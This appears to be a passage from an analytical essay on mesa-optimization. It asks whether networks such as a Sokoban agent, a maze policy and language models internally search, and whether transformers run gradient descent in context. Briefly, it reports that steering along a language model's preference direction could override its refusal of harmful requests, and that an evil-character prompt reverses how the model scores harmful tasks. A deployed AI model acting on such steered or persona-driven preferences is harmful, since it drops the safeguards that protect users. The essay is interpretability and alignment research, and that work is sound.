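2. Others extend each path one square at a time, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. They extend it straight ahead more strongly than around a corner, so a path tends to turn only when it can't continue.
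3. Obstacles produce negative activations. The extension kernels spread these back along the path and erase its last few steps, which lets another path grow.
4. Where two directions compete on the same square, each activation weakens the other until only the stronger one is left.

The researchers tested the third step on a large puzzle where the network first plans a route that runs into a wall. When they changed the negative numbers at the wall to positive ones, the path survived and the network planned to push the box through the wall. Across 512 puzzles, the same change stopped a path from fading in 85.1% of cases in the channels for moves far in the future, and in 48.9% of cases in the channels for the next few moves. They suggest the second figure is lower because negative numbers have other uses in the short-term channels.

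For the fourth step, the researchers built a puzzle with two equally good routes, down then right or right then down. The network at first represented both at similar strengths, but the slightly stronger one soon suppressed the other. When the researchers cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes remained. This shows two options competing within one network, which nobody has yet demonstrated so directly in Leela.

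### Are the path strengths an evaluation function?

Taufeeque and colleagues think the path strengths resemble the action values in a Q-network. Targets strengthen paths that reach them, obstacles weaken paths that hit them, and the stronger path survives.

The strengths pass the three tests fairly well. They apply to both routes in the two-route puzzle, and their order usually predicts which route the network takes. The competition is slightly biased because "down" reinforces itself more than "right" does, and this bias can settle a tie. Changing the strengths also changes the player's moves on many boards.

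What the strengths measure is less clear. Training penalized the network by 0.1 for every move, so an accurate estimate of reward would give a longer route a lower score. Taufeeque and colleagues found no such penalty in the strengths. The network tends to take short routes because its kernels extend paths only one square at a time, so a short path usually connects a box to a target first and then suppresses the competing paths.

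They tested this explanation on a puzzle with two routes, one of 13 squares and one of 7. They started the network with both routes partly drawn, so that each needed only two more squares. The network chose the longer route, which arrived with a higher activation because its last steps were straight. When the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter one still needed two, the network chose the shorter one. This is a single puzzle, but both results fit the explanation.

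Someone who read only the path strengths would therefore conclude that length doesn't affect which route the network chooses, and would fail to predict that it usually chooses short ones. The network's effective objective lies partly in the strengths and partly in how quickly paths grow. The second part counts as explicitly represented only on the loosest reading of that term.

The network also has no separate function that takes a finished route and returns a number. The activation that represents "push right from here" is also that option's score, and the planned rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku raised the same problem. The Sokoban case is stronger because researchers can see how the score depends on where a path leads. Walls and targets raise or lower the path's strength through the same kernels everywhere on the board.

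The same network contains all five things that people call an objective:

| Sense | In the Sokoban network | Does it decide between routes? |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | 10 for solving the puzzle, 1 for each box put on a target, −1 for each box taken off, −0.1 per move | No, it only shaped the weights |
| Output logits | A number for each of the four moves | No, they turn the plan into a move |
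| Represented goal | Channels that mark the targets | Indirectly, because paths grow from targets |
| Prediction of success | A separate output that estimates future reward | Apparently not |
| Evaluation function | Strengths in the path channels | Yes, where two paths compete |

Taufeeque and colleagues guess that the network predicts future reward by counting the active squares in the path channels. If so, the prediction takes the plan's length into account, but the network computes it from the plan and doesn't use it to choose the plan. A researcher who took the output that the designers labeled "value" to be the network's objective would then be mistaken.

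Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that agentic mesa-optimizers exist and that this network is one. They are right if local competition between scored paths is enough to count as an objective, but they haven't found an objective for the puzzle as a whole. Their account covers the path of a single box, but not how the network decides when to leave one box and push another. The network sometimes switches to a different plan when the researchers move the player by one square, and they can't identify why. They also could not interpret 21 of the channels. But they found the same kinds of path channel, extension kernel and competition in four other networks trained from different random starting points.

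The strengths are also tuned to the boards used in training. On much larger boards, they fade as a path gets longer, and the network fails. Multiplying the kernels that maintain its memory by 1.2 let the network solve zigzag puzzles of up to 25 × 25 squares, although it was trained only on 10 × 10 boards. Taufeeque and colleagues treat this fading as a breakdown of the mechanism, not as a preference for short routes.

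### A goal that steers without comparing

A represented goal can guide a network's behavior even when the network has no known process for evaluating alternatives. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* describes a network with 11 channels that track the position of the cheese. By changing activations in these channels, the researchers could send the mouse to squares with no cheese. In 13 × 13 mazes, the normalized probability that the mouse would follow the path to the chosen square averaged 0.647 when they changed one channel and 0.695 when they changed all 11.

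Moving the actual cheese redirected the mouse more reliably, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese. Still, changing one channel is enough to give the network a new destination much of the time, without retraining.

Being able to change the mouse's target is not enough to show that it searches, although a changeable target is one of the proposed signs of search. The mouse could be scoring several routes to the marked square or following a learned rule for stepping towards it. The corridor network follows such a rule, and changing the value it receives for the cheese's position would redirect it just as well. The mouse experiments do not identify two routes with different scores. In the Sokoban network, researchers found both channels that mark the targets and competing paths to them.

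### Value signals in language models

Several studies from 2026 report that language models represent how well things are going or how good an option is. The studies differ on whether these signals affect the models' choices.

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, looked for a prediction of success in Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. They made 300 artificial conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a secret rule, such as "include a dash", and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. They took the first paragraph the player wrote after discovering the rule, and compared the activations on the words before and after the dash (or whatever satisfied the rule):

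$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{after}} - \bar{h}_{\text{before}}$$

The bars denote averages, and $v$ is the direction that Jiang and colleagues call the value axis. The axis generalized to 25 new rules. A word from after the point of success scored higher on it than a word from before that point in more than 95% of comparisons.

Jiang and colleagues also pushed the model's activations along this axis on competition mathematics problems. Pushing towards high value made the model backtrack less and say more often that its answer would be correct. Pushing towards low value made it change direction more often, with phrases such as "Wait". The axis therefore influences whether the model continues with its current approach, but that decision doesn't require a score for any alternative.

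In another experiment, the researchers trained 50 versions of the model to pick a particular word, such as "grapefruit", from a list. They placed each word from the list in the model's answer and measured its value on the axis. The preferred word had the highest value in 36.2% of trials, up from 21% before training. But raising the value of a word in the user's list did not make the model choose it more often. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the axis reflects the model's confidence in its own course, not the desirability of the word. The axis therefore fails the third test as an evaluation function for the words.

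Xu and Yuksekgonul (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, report that a small number of neurons carry much of this kind of information. Their "value neurons" predict the value of the current state, and their "dopamine neurons" track how the prediction turns out from one step to the next. This second quantity is the *temporal difference error*,

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

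where $V(s)$ is the old estimate, $V(s')$ is the estimate one step later, $r$ is any reward in between and $\gamma$ discounts the future. If the model expected success with a probability of 0.5 and now expects 0.7, with no reward and no discounting, the error is 0.2. Xu and Yuksekgonul give causal evidence that the value neurons encode information about reward. They also show that the dopamine neurons can guide a search over possible answers. In that search, however, an outside procedure uses the neurons to compare alternatives, so its success is not evidence that the model itself uses them this way.

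The evidence on choices between options is mixed. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* steered models along a direction that represents the incentives in strategic games. In two Qwen models, this shifted choices more than any of three control directions made by scrambling the incentives. The effect was small in the base model (0.055) and much larger in the version trained to follow instructions (0.421). In a Llama model, one of the main effects was indistinguishable from zero, and even a random direction changed its choices. The paper concludes that the direction gives local control over the Qwen models' behavior, but doesn't claim that it is the one mechanism by which they weigh incentives.

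The closest match to an evaluation function comes from Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They repeatedly gave a model two tasks and let it choose one to do. They computed a utility for each of 6,000 tasks from these choices, then trained a linear probe to predict the utilities from the model's activations. In Gemma-3-27B, the probe's predictions for new tasks correlated with the utilities at 0.867, and this fell only to 0.834 when the training data included no tasks on the same topic.

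The probe's direction also controlled Gemma's choices. Gilg and colleagues showed it 150 pairs of tasks in both orders, and added the direction to the activations for one task while subtracting it from those for the other. Depending on the strength and sign of the change, the probability that Gemma chose the first of these tasks ranged from about 0.01 to 0.99. A random direction of the same size had no effect. The probe's direction worked on pairs of harmless tasks, pairs of harmful tasks, and mixed pairs.

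Gemma's preference vector therefore passes all three tests. It applies to both tasks, its ranking predicts the model's choices, and changing it shifts those choices in the expected direction on many inputs. The steering experiment mainly shows susceptibility, though, because the researchers chose how much of the vector to add. Swapping the amounts that two tasks naturally have, and finding that the choice changes accordingly, would be stronger evidence of recruitment. The vector may also do more than compare tasks, because steering along it could overcome the model's refusal of harmful requests.

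In the larger Qwen-3.5-122B, a probe predicted preferences even better, with a correlation of 0.943, but steering had no comparable effect. Gilg and colleagues suggest the model's different architecture may be the reason. They also found several independent directions that predict preferences, so they claim that such a representation exists, but not that it is unique.

Even in Gemma, the vector doesn't reveal one fixed goal, because what the same direction favors depends on the character the model is playing. Gilg and colleagues compared harmful tasks with harmless versions of the same tasks. With the model in its usual role as an assistant, the probe scored the harmful ones 4.52 points lower on average. When a prompt told the model to play an evil character, the probe scored them 1.15 points higher. A probe trained on a separate model's representations of the same text did not reverse in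 this way, so the change probably reflects Gemma's own evaluation and not just the wording of the conversation.

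## Scoring every option once or expanding options step by step

When Gemma chose between two tasks, it may have scored each task once and picked the one with the higher score. A* also scores its options, but it uses the scores to decide where to look next. People who define search differ, often without saying so, on how much of this repetition they require. There are three possible thresholds:

- The *permissive* threshold accepts a single round, in which the system scores all its options in parallel and takes the best.
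- The *middle* threshold requires several rounds, with the scores from one round determining which candidates the system generates or keeps in the next.
- The *strict* threshold adds that the system must be able to continue for as many rounds as the problem demands.

The definition by Hubinger and colleagues doesn't mention rounds, so it is compatible with all three thresholds. Demski takes a permissive view in *Selection vs Control*. His most basic example of selection is a filter, which accepts some options and rejects others, though he adds that a filter has limited power to optimize because it runs only once. NicholasKees and janus are closer to the middle threshold, observing that typical search algorithms generate and evaluate candidates, then use the evaluations to refine the space of solutions over several rounds. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* applies something like the strict threshold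 when it argues that transformers very likely can't do tree search, because tree search takes a variable number of steps.

### What a second round adds

The combination safe shows how much repetition can help. Someone who can only test whole combinations may need a million tries. If the safe clicks when each of the three numbers is right, the person can find the first number in at most 100 tries, keep it, and move on to the next, so 300 tries are always enough. Each click determines which combinations the person tries next.

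A single round can still work well. Demski points out that a system can check every option and output the best one if evaluating each one takes little enough computation. In the four-point graph from the A* example, only four routes from S to G avoid visiting a point twice, and their lengths are 6, 7, 7 and 12. A system that already had all four as candidates would find the shortest by scoring each once.

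Scoring once and expanding step by step differ when the candidates are only the first moves. Scoring each candidate once picks A, as A* does, but the program has to expand A to find the shorter route to B that is part of the best solution.

A mouse that scored its next moves once at every point would also go S–A–B–G, with its steps taking the place of the program's expansions. But if A turned out to be a dead end, the mouse would have to walk back, whereas A* would take B from the frontier, which uses only computing time.

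### Expansion without scores

*Breadth-first search* expands points in the order it found them. On the same graph, it expands S and finds A and B, then expands A and finds G. It returns S–A–G, which has a total edge weight of 7 but as few steps as any route.

Breadth-first search runs for several rounds, each building on the points from the one before. If that were enough to meet the middle threshold, someone trying the safe's combinations in numerical order would also meet it, because each combination is the previous one plus one. That person learns from a failed attempt only that it failed. The middle threshold therefore has to require that scores guide the process, or it hardly differs from the permissive one.

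Whether scores guide breadth-first search depends on the objective. If every edge had length 1 and every estimate were 0, A* would score each point by its number of steps from S and expand points in the same order as breadth-first search, apart from ties. If the task is to find the route with the fewest steps, this number is part of the objective, so breadth-first search passes the middle threshold. If any route will do, the number of steps doesn't indicate which points are more promising. The only relevant evaluation is then checking whether a point is the goal, so breadth-first search fails it.

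### How far a fixed number of layers can reach

An ordinary transformer runs each layer only once per forward pass, so six layers that each followed one edge of a graph could follow at most six edges.

A network can reach further by joining partial paths. Suppose nine points form a chain in which 1 leads to 2, 2 leads to 3, and so on. At first, the position for each point stores only the next point. In one layer, position 1 can look up what position 2 has stored and add point 3. The other positions do the same in parallel, so position 3 now stores points 4 and 5.

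| Merging layers so far | Position 1 looks up | Farthest point it stores | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | position 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | position 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | position 5 | 9 | 8 |

This takes parallel work at every position, including positions that turn out not to matter.

Attention can even triple the reach with each layer. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified transformer whose input is a matrix $A$, with a 1 where two points are neighbors or the same point and a 0 everywhere else. An attention layer can multiply three copies of its input, and $A^3$ has a positive entry wherever two points are at most three steps apart, so $L$ layers can reach $3^L$ steps. Ye and colleagues also prove that a network without negative weights can't exceed this limit, because it will fail on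 some graph with a path of $3^L + 1$ steps. The networks they trained were allowed negative weights but reached the same limit. Two-layer networks were more than 99% accurate on points up to 9 steps apart, and three-layer networks on points up to 27 steps apart, but both were unreliable beyond that.

A transformer that looks ahead before each move needs some of its layers for other work. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* constructs a transformer with $k$ layers that looks $1 + 2^{k-3}$ steps ahead, which is 2 steps with three layers, 9 with six and 129 with ten. The transformer checks only whether a move can lead to the goal within that distance. If several moves can, it takes the first in a fixed order, even if another would reach the goal sooner.

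### What the complexity results assume

In one forward pass, a transformer with a fixed number of layers probably can't determine whether two points are connected in graphs of unlimited size. *Let Me Think!* (2025) sets out the argument. Computer scientists have shown that transformers with fixed depth and limited numerical precision can't do more than TC⁰, a class of circuits that also have fixed depth and whose size grows only polynomially with the input. A common conjecture, which nobody has proved, is that such circuits can't determine whether two points in a graph are connected. If it is true, these transformers can't either, as long as their size also grows only polynomially.

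However, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) prove in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that a transformer can solve graph connectivity if it repeats a block of layers about $\log n$ times for an input of length $n$. An ordinary transformer can therefore handle graphs up to a size that grows exponentially with its depth. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that 32 layers are enough for graphs with 128 points and 80 layers for 2.1 billion. Widening the network instead is much less efficient, because its width would have to grow faster than any polynomial in $n$.

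*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) relates transformers to groups of computers that exchange messages in rounds. When each computer has limited memory, every known method for deciding connectivity in sparse graphs appears to need about $\log n$ rounds. If no better method exists, transformers of limited width need at least about $\log n$ layers for this task.

Merrill and Sabharwal prove their result by choosing weights for an idealized transformer that attends only to the best-matching positions, which doesn't show that training would produce those weights. Graph connectivity is also a yes-or-no problem, which a network can solve without choosing between options. The results limit how far a search inside one forward pass could reach, but they are not evidence that trained transformers search.

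### Climbing a tree from the goal

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a six-layer transformer to write the path from the root of a tree to a goal. Each tree has 16 points, and each point has at most two children. The prompt lists the edges in random order and names the root and the goal, which is always a *leaf*, a point with no children. After training on 150,000 trees, the model wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new ones.

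The model works backwards from the goal. Its first layer adds the name of each point's parent to that point's position, and copies the goal to the position where the model will write its next move. Each later layer can look up the parent of the last point found. If the path is root, X, Y, goal, the second layer finds Y, the third finds X and the fourth finds the root, so the next move is X. The model has five layers for these lookups, so this method works for goals up to five steps away.

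To test this account, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced a layer's attention output with the same layer's attention output for another tree that had the same point at the same height above the goal. If the output encodes only that point, the replacement should make no difference. For goals up to five steps away, the model kept close to 100% of its performance.

When the goal is farther away, the model also climbs from other points in the tree at the same time. It stores these partial paths at the positions of tokens it doesn't need, such as commas, and joins them in the last layers. A probe could read the partial paths fairly accurately. Replacing them with paths from other trees had no effect when the goal was up to four steps away, almost no effect at five steps, and a significant effect beyond that.

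The climb repeats one step as many as five times without evaluating anything, because each point in a tree has only one parent and there is never an alternative to reject. The model solves the problem in the direction that requires no search.

The model's fallback method for long paths is closer to the generate-and-evaluate definition. The last two layers raise the logits of the current point's children and lower those of leaves, so a child with children of its own tends to score higher than a child that is a leaf. This method scores several options, but only once and only one step ahead. Brinkmann and colleagues analyzed in detail only prompts that list the edges from the leaves upwards, although the model was trained on shuffled lists. They saw similar mechanisms with other orders.

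### Merging sets of reachable points

Working backwards from the goal is not enough in a graph where points can have several predecessors. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* reports experiments on such graphs, with one-way edges and no cycles. The model received the edges, a start and a goal, and had to name the next point on a path to the goal.

The researchers measured each problem's *lookahead*, roughly the number of steps the model must look ahead to tell the right first move from the wrong ones. In simple random graphs this is usually one or two, so they also generated graphs in which every lookahead up to 20 was equally common and obvious shortcuts didn't work. They trained six-layer models on 883 million examples, with graphs of up to 41 points. The model trained on the specially designed graphs solved almost all test problems, while one trained on simple random graphs often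 failed when the lookahead was large.

The researchers changed individual attention weights in the successful model and recorded which changes affected the answer. They then used activation patching to find what information each important connection relied on. In most of the examples they analyzed, the position for each point stored a set of points reachable from it, and successive layers merged these sets. They did not find this algorithm when they applied the same analysis to a network with random weights.

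Each merge can in principle double the reach, but the trained networks often merged smaller sets than they could have. They had more layers than the training examples required, so they didn't need to double the reach every time. The paper uses this to explain why a model trained on lookaheads up to 12 could handle 13 and 14 but nothing greater. It had learned to merge sets, but not in a way that made full use of its layers.

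Larger graphs were also harder to learn. Eight-layer networks were trained 14 times for each graph size, and the share that learned the task fell to almost zero as the graphs grew. Making the network larger didn't reliably help on graphs of up to 31 points. The paper concludes that scale alone won't produce robust search, but says that much larger models might behave differently. The first of these experiments used networks with only 16 numbers in each hidden vector, so its results are weak evidence about language models with billions of weights.

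Ye and colleagues found one reason training can fail even when a network has enough layers. They trained two-layer transformers to determine which pairs of points in 20-point random graphs are connected. The transformers were almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind, but almost always made mistakes on a graph made of two separate ten-point chains. Each chain's longest path has nine steps, which two layers can handle.

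The networks had learned a heuristic because some training graphs contained connected points more than nine steps apart, too far for the networks to link by joining paths. They could often still answer correctly by guessing that two points are connected if both have many neighbors. When Ye and colleagues removed the graphs with such distant points from the training data, transformers of the same design also succeeded on the two chains.

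### Does merging evaluate anything?

Suppose a start S leads to A and B, and only B leads to the goal G. After merging, the position for A might store A and C, and the position for B might store B, D and G. The network then checks which set contains G, scores A as 0 and B as 1, and moves to B. This last step meets the permissive threshold because it scores both moves, and either could lose, depending on where the goal is.

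Merging reachable sets is a graph computation that prepares for one round of evaluation. The network doesn't score any set while merging. If C were the goal instead of G, it could build exactly the same sets, and only the final check would change. It could also merge backwards, by storing the points from which each point can be reached, again without scoring anything. The procedure takes several rounds, but it fails the middle threshold because evaluation comes only at the end.

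A small change would make it pass. The network could store the cost of the cheapest known route between each pair of points, and update it with

$$d_{\text{new}}(u, v) = \min_m \big[\,d(u, m) + d(m, v)\,\big]$$

where $m$ is any point, including $u$ or $v$, and the cost from a point to itself is 0. On the four-point graph, the first round lowers the cost from S to B from 4 to 3, and finds a route from S to G that costs 7. The second round combines the new route to B with the edge from B to G and lowers this to 6.

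Each round doubles the reach here too, but it also compares partial routes and keeps only the shortest. The routes it keeps determine what the next round can combine, as the middle threshold requires. Dynamic programming for the knapsack problem meets the threshold for the same reason. An experimenter could look for such a procedure in a network by raising the stored distance from A to B from 2 to 4 and checking whether later layers then use the direct edge from S to B. Training in the path-finding experiments did little to favor this procedure, since any route to the goal counted as correct in the general graphs and each tree contained only one route.

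### Running the same layers again

A *looped transformer* applies the same block of layers repeatedly, so it has to learn a repeated step only once, and it can run for more or fewer loops after training. The Sokoban network also reuses its layers, and it keeps its activations between moves. Such networks don't automatically meet the strict threshold, because more loops can make their answers worse.

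Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, studied a looped block simple enough that they could work out mathematically what it learns. Its task is to determine which points in a graph are connected. The input is a matrix $P$ that mixes each point with its neighbors. After $t$ loops, the block computes

$$H_t = E + \gamma^{(3^t - 1)/2}\,\big(P^{3^t} - E\big)$$

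The matrix $E$ links all points equally, whether or not a path connects them. The number $\gamma$ depends on the weights. If $\gamma$ is exactly 1, the formula reduces to $P^{3^t}$, and each loop triples the distance that information travels. But after a limited number of training loops, the graph-dependent part of the result still contains errors. Training can reduce the average loss by shrinking this part a little, so it leaves $\gamma$ slightly below 1.

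The shrinkage builds up with each loop: if $\gamma$ were 0.999, the graph-dependent part would keep 99% of its weight after three loops, 69% after six and 4% after eight. By then, points that no path connects would look almost as strongly linked as connected ones.

Yang and colleagues trained a block with three loops on graphs made of separate four-point paths. With six loops, it correctly classified every pair of points in two separate 16-point paths. With too few loops it missed real connections, and with too many it reported connections between the two paths. Training with more loops widened the range of loop counts that worked.

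*Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) describes a similar limit. Its looped transformers had to name, in order, the points reached from a starting point in an eight-point graph. Training for repeated use covered 16 loops, and all twelve models became less accurate beyond their training range. However, Yang and colleagues cite looped language models that improved when run for more loops at inference.

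A procedure that can run indefinitely doesn't necessarily meet the strict threshold. It must keep giving good answers after many rounds, and something must determine when to stop. A* stops when it takes the goal from the frontier. Yang and colleagues chose the number of loops in their experiments. Their block also doesn't compare candidate routes, so repetition alone doesn't make it a generate-and-evaluate search.

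A model can also repeat a step by reading its own output. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* describes a two-layer transformer that explores a graph by *depth-first search*, following one route until it gets stuck and then backtracking. The transformer writes down each move and reads the list of moves before making the next one. One attention head gives a high score to neighbors the transformer hasn't visited, and another gives a lower score to the point it came from. The highest-scoring move is therefore to an unvisited neighbor if there is one, and back along the route if there isn't.

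The paper also proves that gradient-based training can find this method when the first layer is fixed and all training graphs have the same shape. In an experiment, the model eventually chose a valid move in all 64,325 test positions from 300 random 16-point graphs. Each forward pass scores the moves only once, but the passes continue until the model finds the goal or has nowhere left to search. The scores prevent pointless repetition but don't measure how promising a new point is. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) similarly examines whether one-layer transformers can find paths in trees by writing more steps instead of using more layers.

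### What each threshold excludes

| System | Permissive | Middle | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal classifier | If labels count as candidates | No | No |
| Climbing a tree from the goal | No | No | No |
| Merging reachable sets | At the last step | No | No |
| DENDRAL | Yes | No | No |
| TreeQN with a depth of two | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sokoban network | Yes | Yes | Only until its path strengths fade |
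| A* | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The permissive threshold suits people who don't want to overlook any choice that depends on scores, but it can miss planning. It excludes the transformer's climb through a tree, which works back from a goal through several intermediate points to a first move, because the climb has only one candidate at a time. This seems closer to planning than anything the animal classifier does, yet the classifier may meet the threshold.

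Supporters of the middle threshold often take handwritten search programs as their model, but the threshold excludes one of these, DENDRAL. DENDRAL generates all its molecules before scoring any of them, so no score leads it to generate a new one. Minimax and TreeQN expand every move regardless of the scores, and they meet the threshold only because a system can meet it by using scores to determine which candidates to *keep*.

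Under the middle threshold, whether a program counts as searching also depends on how long evaluation takes. Suppose a program improves its plans over many rounds because checking every possible plan would take too long. On a much faster computer, its programmer might replace the rounds with a single pass that scores every plan. The new program would choose at least as well by the same objective, but it would no longer count as searching.

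The strict threshold includes only systems that can make better plans when given more time, which may be the systems that matter most for safety. But it excludes TreeQN, the most concrete example in the 2019 paper, because TreeQN always stops at a fixed depth. It also excludes any search that an ordinary transformer could run in one forward pass, even if the transformer had enough layers for every problem that fits in its input.

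Merrill and Sabharwal point out that a looped transformer with a fixed number of loops is a special case of an ordinary transformer. Two networks could therefore generate the same candidates, score them identically and make the same choice on every input they ever receive. Only the one that could run for more loops would pass the strict threshold, because of what it might do on a larger problem.

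## Whether gradient descent inside a network is a search

Gradient descent improves an answer over several rounds, as A* does, but it keeps only one answer at a time and changes it by following a slope. Engineers normally run it from outside a network, to train it. Since 2022, several research groups have argued that transformers also learn to run it inside a forward pass, on examples in the prompt. Whether such a network searches depends largely on whether successive versions of one answer count as candidates.

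The argument concerns *in-context learning*, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input while its weights stay the same.

### One attention layer as one gradient step

Johannes von Oswald and co-authors gave the basic result in 2022, in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*. Suppose a prompt contains two examples $(x, y)$, namely (1, 2) and (2, 4), and asks for the $y$ that goes with $x = 3$. A simple model predicts $y = wx$ with a single weight $w$. Its squared error on the examples, and the slope of that error, are

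$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i (w x_i - y_i)^2, \qquad L'(w) = \sum_i (w x_i - y_i)\,x_i$$

At $w = 0$ the slope is −(2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = −10. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent moves the weight to 1, so the prediction for 3 is 3.

A *linear attention* layer leaves out the softmax and uses its matching scores directly as weights. Let each example's key be its $x$ and its value be its $y$, let the query be 3, and let the layer multiply its result by 0.1. It returns

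$$0.1\,\big[\,2\,(1 \times 3) + 4\,(2 \times 3)\,\big] = 0.1 \times 30 = 3$$

The two routes always agree when the weight starts at 0, because they differ only in the order of multiplication. With a step size $\eta$ and a query $x_q$,

$$\Big(\eta \sum_i y_i x_i\Big)\, x_q = \eta \sum_i y_i\, (x_i x_q)$$

The left side takes a gradient step and then applies the new weight. The right side adds up the known answers, each weighted by how well its example matches the query. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that this is also linear kernel regression, a description that involves no steps or descent.

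To take a second step, the layers change the data instead of the weight. The first layer subtracts from each $y$ the part that the new weight already predicts, which turns the targets 2 and 4 into 1 and 2. It does the same at the query's position, which started at 0 and now holds −3, the negative of the prediction. An identical second layer uses the remaining targets and subtracts 0.1 × [1 × 3 + 2 × 6] = 1.5, so the position holds −4.5 and the prediction is 4.5. Ordinary gradient descent gives the same prediction, because the slope at $w = 1$ is −5, the weight moves to 1.5, and 1.5 × 3 = 4.5.

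| Steps taken | Weight $w$ | Error $L$ | Remaining targets | Prediction for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 2 and 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 1 and 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.625 | 0.5 and 1 | 4.5 |
| Exact least squares | 2 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 6 |

The attention layers compute only the last two columns. Neither $w$ nor $L$ is among their activations.

Training can find these layers. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that a single linear attention layer can do no better on a standard regression task than take one gradient step. The sceptical essay *no convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation* also accepts the one-layer result, because the trained layer and a gradient step respond identically to small changes in the input. The essay adds that the result is less surprising than it sounds, since a linear layer can compute few functions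 and one gradient step on a linear model is one of them.

### Deeper networks and faster methods

The 2022 networks were trained directly on regression problems, whereas language models are trained to predict the next token. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) therefore trained transformers to predict the next item in a sequence of vectors. A new random linear rule generated each sequence, so memorizing one rule would not help.

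The first layer learned to copy each observation next to the one that followed it, which gave later layers training pairs. When these pairs were supplied directly, a single linear layer learned one gradient step almost exactly. Six-layer linear networks learned both to reduce the prediction error from layer to layer and to rescale the problem so that each step removed more of the error. Von Oswald and colleagues could describe each attention head in such a network with 16 numbers instead of 3,200.

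For full transformers with softmax and MLPs, their evidence is less direct. As sequences get longer, the error of a seven-layer network falls almost as it does for seven steps of their theoretical algorithm, and probes can read the expected intermediate quantities. Neither finding establishes that the network runs that algorithm. They call the process a mesa-optimizer, in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, and say that more work is needed on its occurrence outside controlled settings.

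Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argue that deep transformers learn something faster than gradient descent. Their candidate algorithm, Iterative Newton, gradually works out the inverse of a matrix. In the two-example problem the matrix is just the number 1² + 2² = 5, and the algorithm improves an estimate $M$ of 1/5 with the rule

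$$M_{\text{new}} = 2M - 5M^2$$

Starting from 0.1, the estimate goes to 0.15, 0.1875 and 0.1992. Multiplying each estimate by 10, the sum of the products $x_i y_i$, gives weights of 1, 1.5, 1.875 and 1.992. Gradient descent needs eight steps to get that close to 2. When Fu and colleagues fitted a separate readout to every layer of a trained transformer, each middle layer made about as much progress as three Newton iterations, and some layers matched hundreds of gradient steps. They also cite a later finding that a variant of gradient descent can imitate Iterative Newton, so the two accounts are more similar than they sound.

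More recent papers add to the list of possible algorithms. *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners* (2026) cites a proof that the best looped linear transformer for such tasks takes several rescaled gradient steps. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) reports that linear attention can also approximate the closed-form answer, which here is 10 divided by 5. A network that did this would solve the problem directly, as Gauss–Jordan elimination does.

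### Does the algorithm survive unfamiliar data?

Doubling every $x$, including the query, leaves the least-squares prediction unchanged. If the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) with a query of 3 become (2, 2) and (4, 4) with a query of 6, least squares still predicts 6, but the attention layer's prediction rises from 3 to 12. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) uses this kind of rescaling to argue that a trained one-layer transformer doesn't run least squares, even where its predictions look similar. However, a single gradient step with a fixed step size also gives 12, so the test doesn't count against gradient descent.

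*Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) describes a test that bears on gradient descent. The researchers trained a 12-layer transformer on regression problems and gave it unusual targets while keeping the spread of the inputs the same. Gradient descent from zero should handle these targets, since multiplying them all by ten multiplies its prediction by ten. The transformer did badly. A network of another design, trained to perform precise gradient steps and then applied repeatedly, had 10,000 times less error on such targets. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) reviews a similar failure and considers it more consistent with memorized features of the training distribution than with a general algorithm. *From Approximation to Emergence* takes the milder view that in-context learning is a real algorithm, but one shaped by the training distribution.

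The evidence is weakest for ordinary language models. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) distinguishes the claim that *some* transformer weights carry out gradient descent on a given task from the claim that ordinary pretraining produces weights that do so on any task. The constructions support only the first claim. They also need key and query matrices that are more than 99.99% zeros, while those in Meta's language model LLaMA-7B have far fewer zeros. However, a change of coordinates can fill in the zeros without changing what a layer computes, so this objection is not decisive.

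Shen and colleagues make a better argument, based on the order of the examples. Gradient descent on a whole batch gives the same result regardless of their order, but language models are sensitive to it. This rules out plain gradient descent but not every similar algorithm, since a transformer that reads from left to right can update each example using only the ones before it. Von Oswald and colleagues note that stacking their gradient layers under this restriction gives a different, biased algorithm.

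The essay on gradient descent in activations raises a more basic difficulty. If a prompt lists three countries with their capitals and then asks about Germany, the model already has "Berlin" stored in its weights. The examples only show it which task to do, and it isn't clear what squared error the model could be reducing.

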